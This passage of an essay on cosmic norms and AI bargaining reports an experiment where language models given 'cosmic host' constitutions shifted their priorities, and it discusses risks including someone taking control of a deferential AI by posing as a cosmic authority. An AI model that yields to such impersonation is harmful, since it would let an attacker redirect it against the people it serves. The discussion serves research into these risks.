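The critique gives reasons to doubt several of the links. Advanced civilizations may not want to influence anyone. They might stay hidden out of fear, or sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and computation more efficient, then wake up with views that differ from what the others have agreed on. If most advanced civilizations stay outside the host, its preferences have less moral authority. And if one member is far stronger than the rest, the "norms" may be that member's orders.

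Norms between neighbouring civilizations that meet might cover only what each can check at the border. Such norms would not protect victims deep inside a civilization's territory, where the suffering that matters most could occur.

The critique also suggests norms that cooperative civilizations might share: keep an accurate picture of the world, give some weight to every being that can be harmed, put the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperate in proportion to similarity, and avoid irreversible steps. It notes that the priority on suffering is disputed. The list looks a lot like the views of people who already worry about s-risks, which is a reason not to count on alien civilizations sharing it.

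### Testing language models on cosmic norms

No one can yet test whether a superintelligence would discover and follow cosmic norms. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested the narrower question of whether written instructions about such norms change what language models choose.

Six AI delegates, each with a different moral outlook, amended a 37-clause constitution modelled on an early one from Anthropic. Five represented established traditions, such as Kantian ethics and Buddhism, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. Another model combined their amendments into one constitution for an AI with 10% credence in the host and one for an AI with 90%. The researcher then gave several models both constitutions as instructions, along with 30 invented dilemmas. Each dilemma required the model to prioritize human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's presumed wishes.

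Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's wishes in 18% of cases. That fell to 3% with the 10% constitution and rose to 35% with the 90% one. Gemini 3 Flash shifted even more towards the host. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI moved less, and GPT-5.1 moved away from it. Three models from Anthropic responded to the same 90% constitution in different ways:

| Change, in percentage points | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | The host's wishes |
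|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Another constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only the advice on choosing policies that similar agents could share. It moved Gemini 3 Pro even further towards the host, by 25 points. This suggests that the model responded to the reasoning and not just to the mentions of aliens and simulations. But this version also dropped the rule that preventing severe suffering comes first, which could explain some of the shift.

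The rule about suffering changed several models' choices in a dilemma about a machine that serves cosmic coordination by making trillions of simulated beings suffer. They kept the machine running without a constitution but chose to end the suffering when given the 90% constitution. A version of the Chinese model Qwen3 that reasons step by step argued that tolerating such suffering would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation, while the version that answers directly kept the machine running.

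The evidence is thin. Most results come from three runs, language models wrote the dilemmas from science fiction and myth, and a change of three points amounts to about one dilemma in 30. Newer models have replaced most of those tested. The researcher also gave the models the constitutions as instructions rather than training them on the text, so the results are weak evidence about values that developers train into a model. Still, three models from one company derived different priorities from the same constitution. Anyone who wants to determine in advance how an AI system will treat aliens would therefore have to test its behaviour rather than rely on its constitution.

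### What a modest programme could deliver

A small research programme could write design requirements for the AI systems that will govern expansion. These systems should be able to postpone a bargain they don't understand, and recognise harmless substitutes for threats, such as surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements. They should also have goals that a moderate amount of resources can satisfy. Bostrom observes that most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, and a system with similar preferences has less reason to gamble on a war.

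The programme could also produce a **list of commitments to avoid**:

- demanding a fixed share of space whatever the other side has committed to
- threatening to create suffering, even in retaliation
- building devices that carry out a threat unless someone stops them
- obeying demands that the system has only inferred
- deferring to anyone who claims to speak for a higher cosmic authority

These are easier to agree on than a complete bargaining strategy because they leave later agents free to choose one. *Carving up the future* similarly argues that people who disagree about which future to aim for can still agree on which futures to rule out.

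Finally, research could settle **how to shape a launch and when to delay it**. Forethought, which wants every ship to carry an AI that enforces rules, suggests waiting until people have had enough time to reflect on those rules, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature. Distant aliens are little reason to hurry, because a short delay would lose very little territory. Rivals on Earth are a much bigger obstacle to waiting, so a delay would need an agreement among all groups able to launch.

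An agreement to delay the first interstellar launch would need a clear condition for ending the delay, because a temporary ban can become hard to lift. Bostrom describes this risk for pauses in AI development. If the leading developer stops for six months to check its safety measures, competitors will soon catch up, so the pause tends to end by itself. A worldwide ban of the same length could harden public opinion and create agencies with an interest in prolonging it. Bostrom also tentatively thinks that the "cosmic host", the powerful beings or civilizations that may already exist, would dislike delays that make it more likely that humanity never builds superintelligence. Someone who doubts that the host exists can ignore that reason, but the risk of a prolonged ban would remain.

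### How it could backfire

Research meant to keep a bad policy from being locked in could instead help lock one in. If developers believe they have only a year or two, they may build in the first rule that looks respectable. A rule never to yield to threats, for example, could turn a dispute over who owns a galaxy into a war if each side sees the other as the extortionist. Work on credible commitments could also help extortionists, and attempts to predict rivals could encourage simulations that might contain suffering.

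The programme might also distract people from the more basic problem of alignment, which means making sure that an AI pursues the goals its developers intend. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their best researchers. If developers can't reliably give a system any goal, they can't give it good bargaining habits either.

An AI that works as intended could still be unsuited to the civilizations it meets. In one of the project's recorded conversations, two copies of Gemini discussed an AI trained to expect a "United Nations of Stars". If its neighbours were predatory, its friendly signals would reveal where to attack. They also raised the risk that someone could take control of a deferential AI by posing as the cosmic authority.

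If a trusting design lowers the chance of a terrible conflict from 10% to 5% with a cooperative neighbour but raises it from 20% to 30% with a predatory one, it reduces the overall risk only when more than two thirds of neighbours are cooperative. Nobody knows that proportion, and estimating it is the part of Buhler's proposal that would be most clearly useful before a launch.
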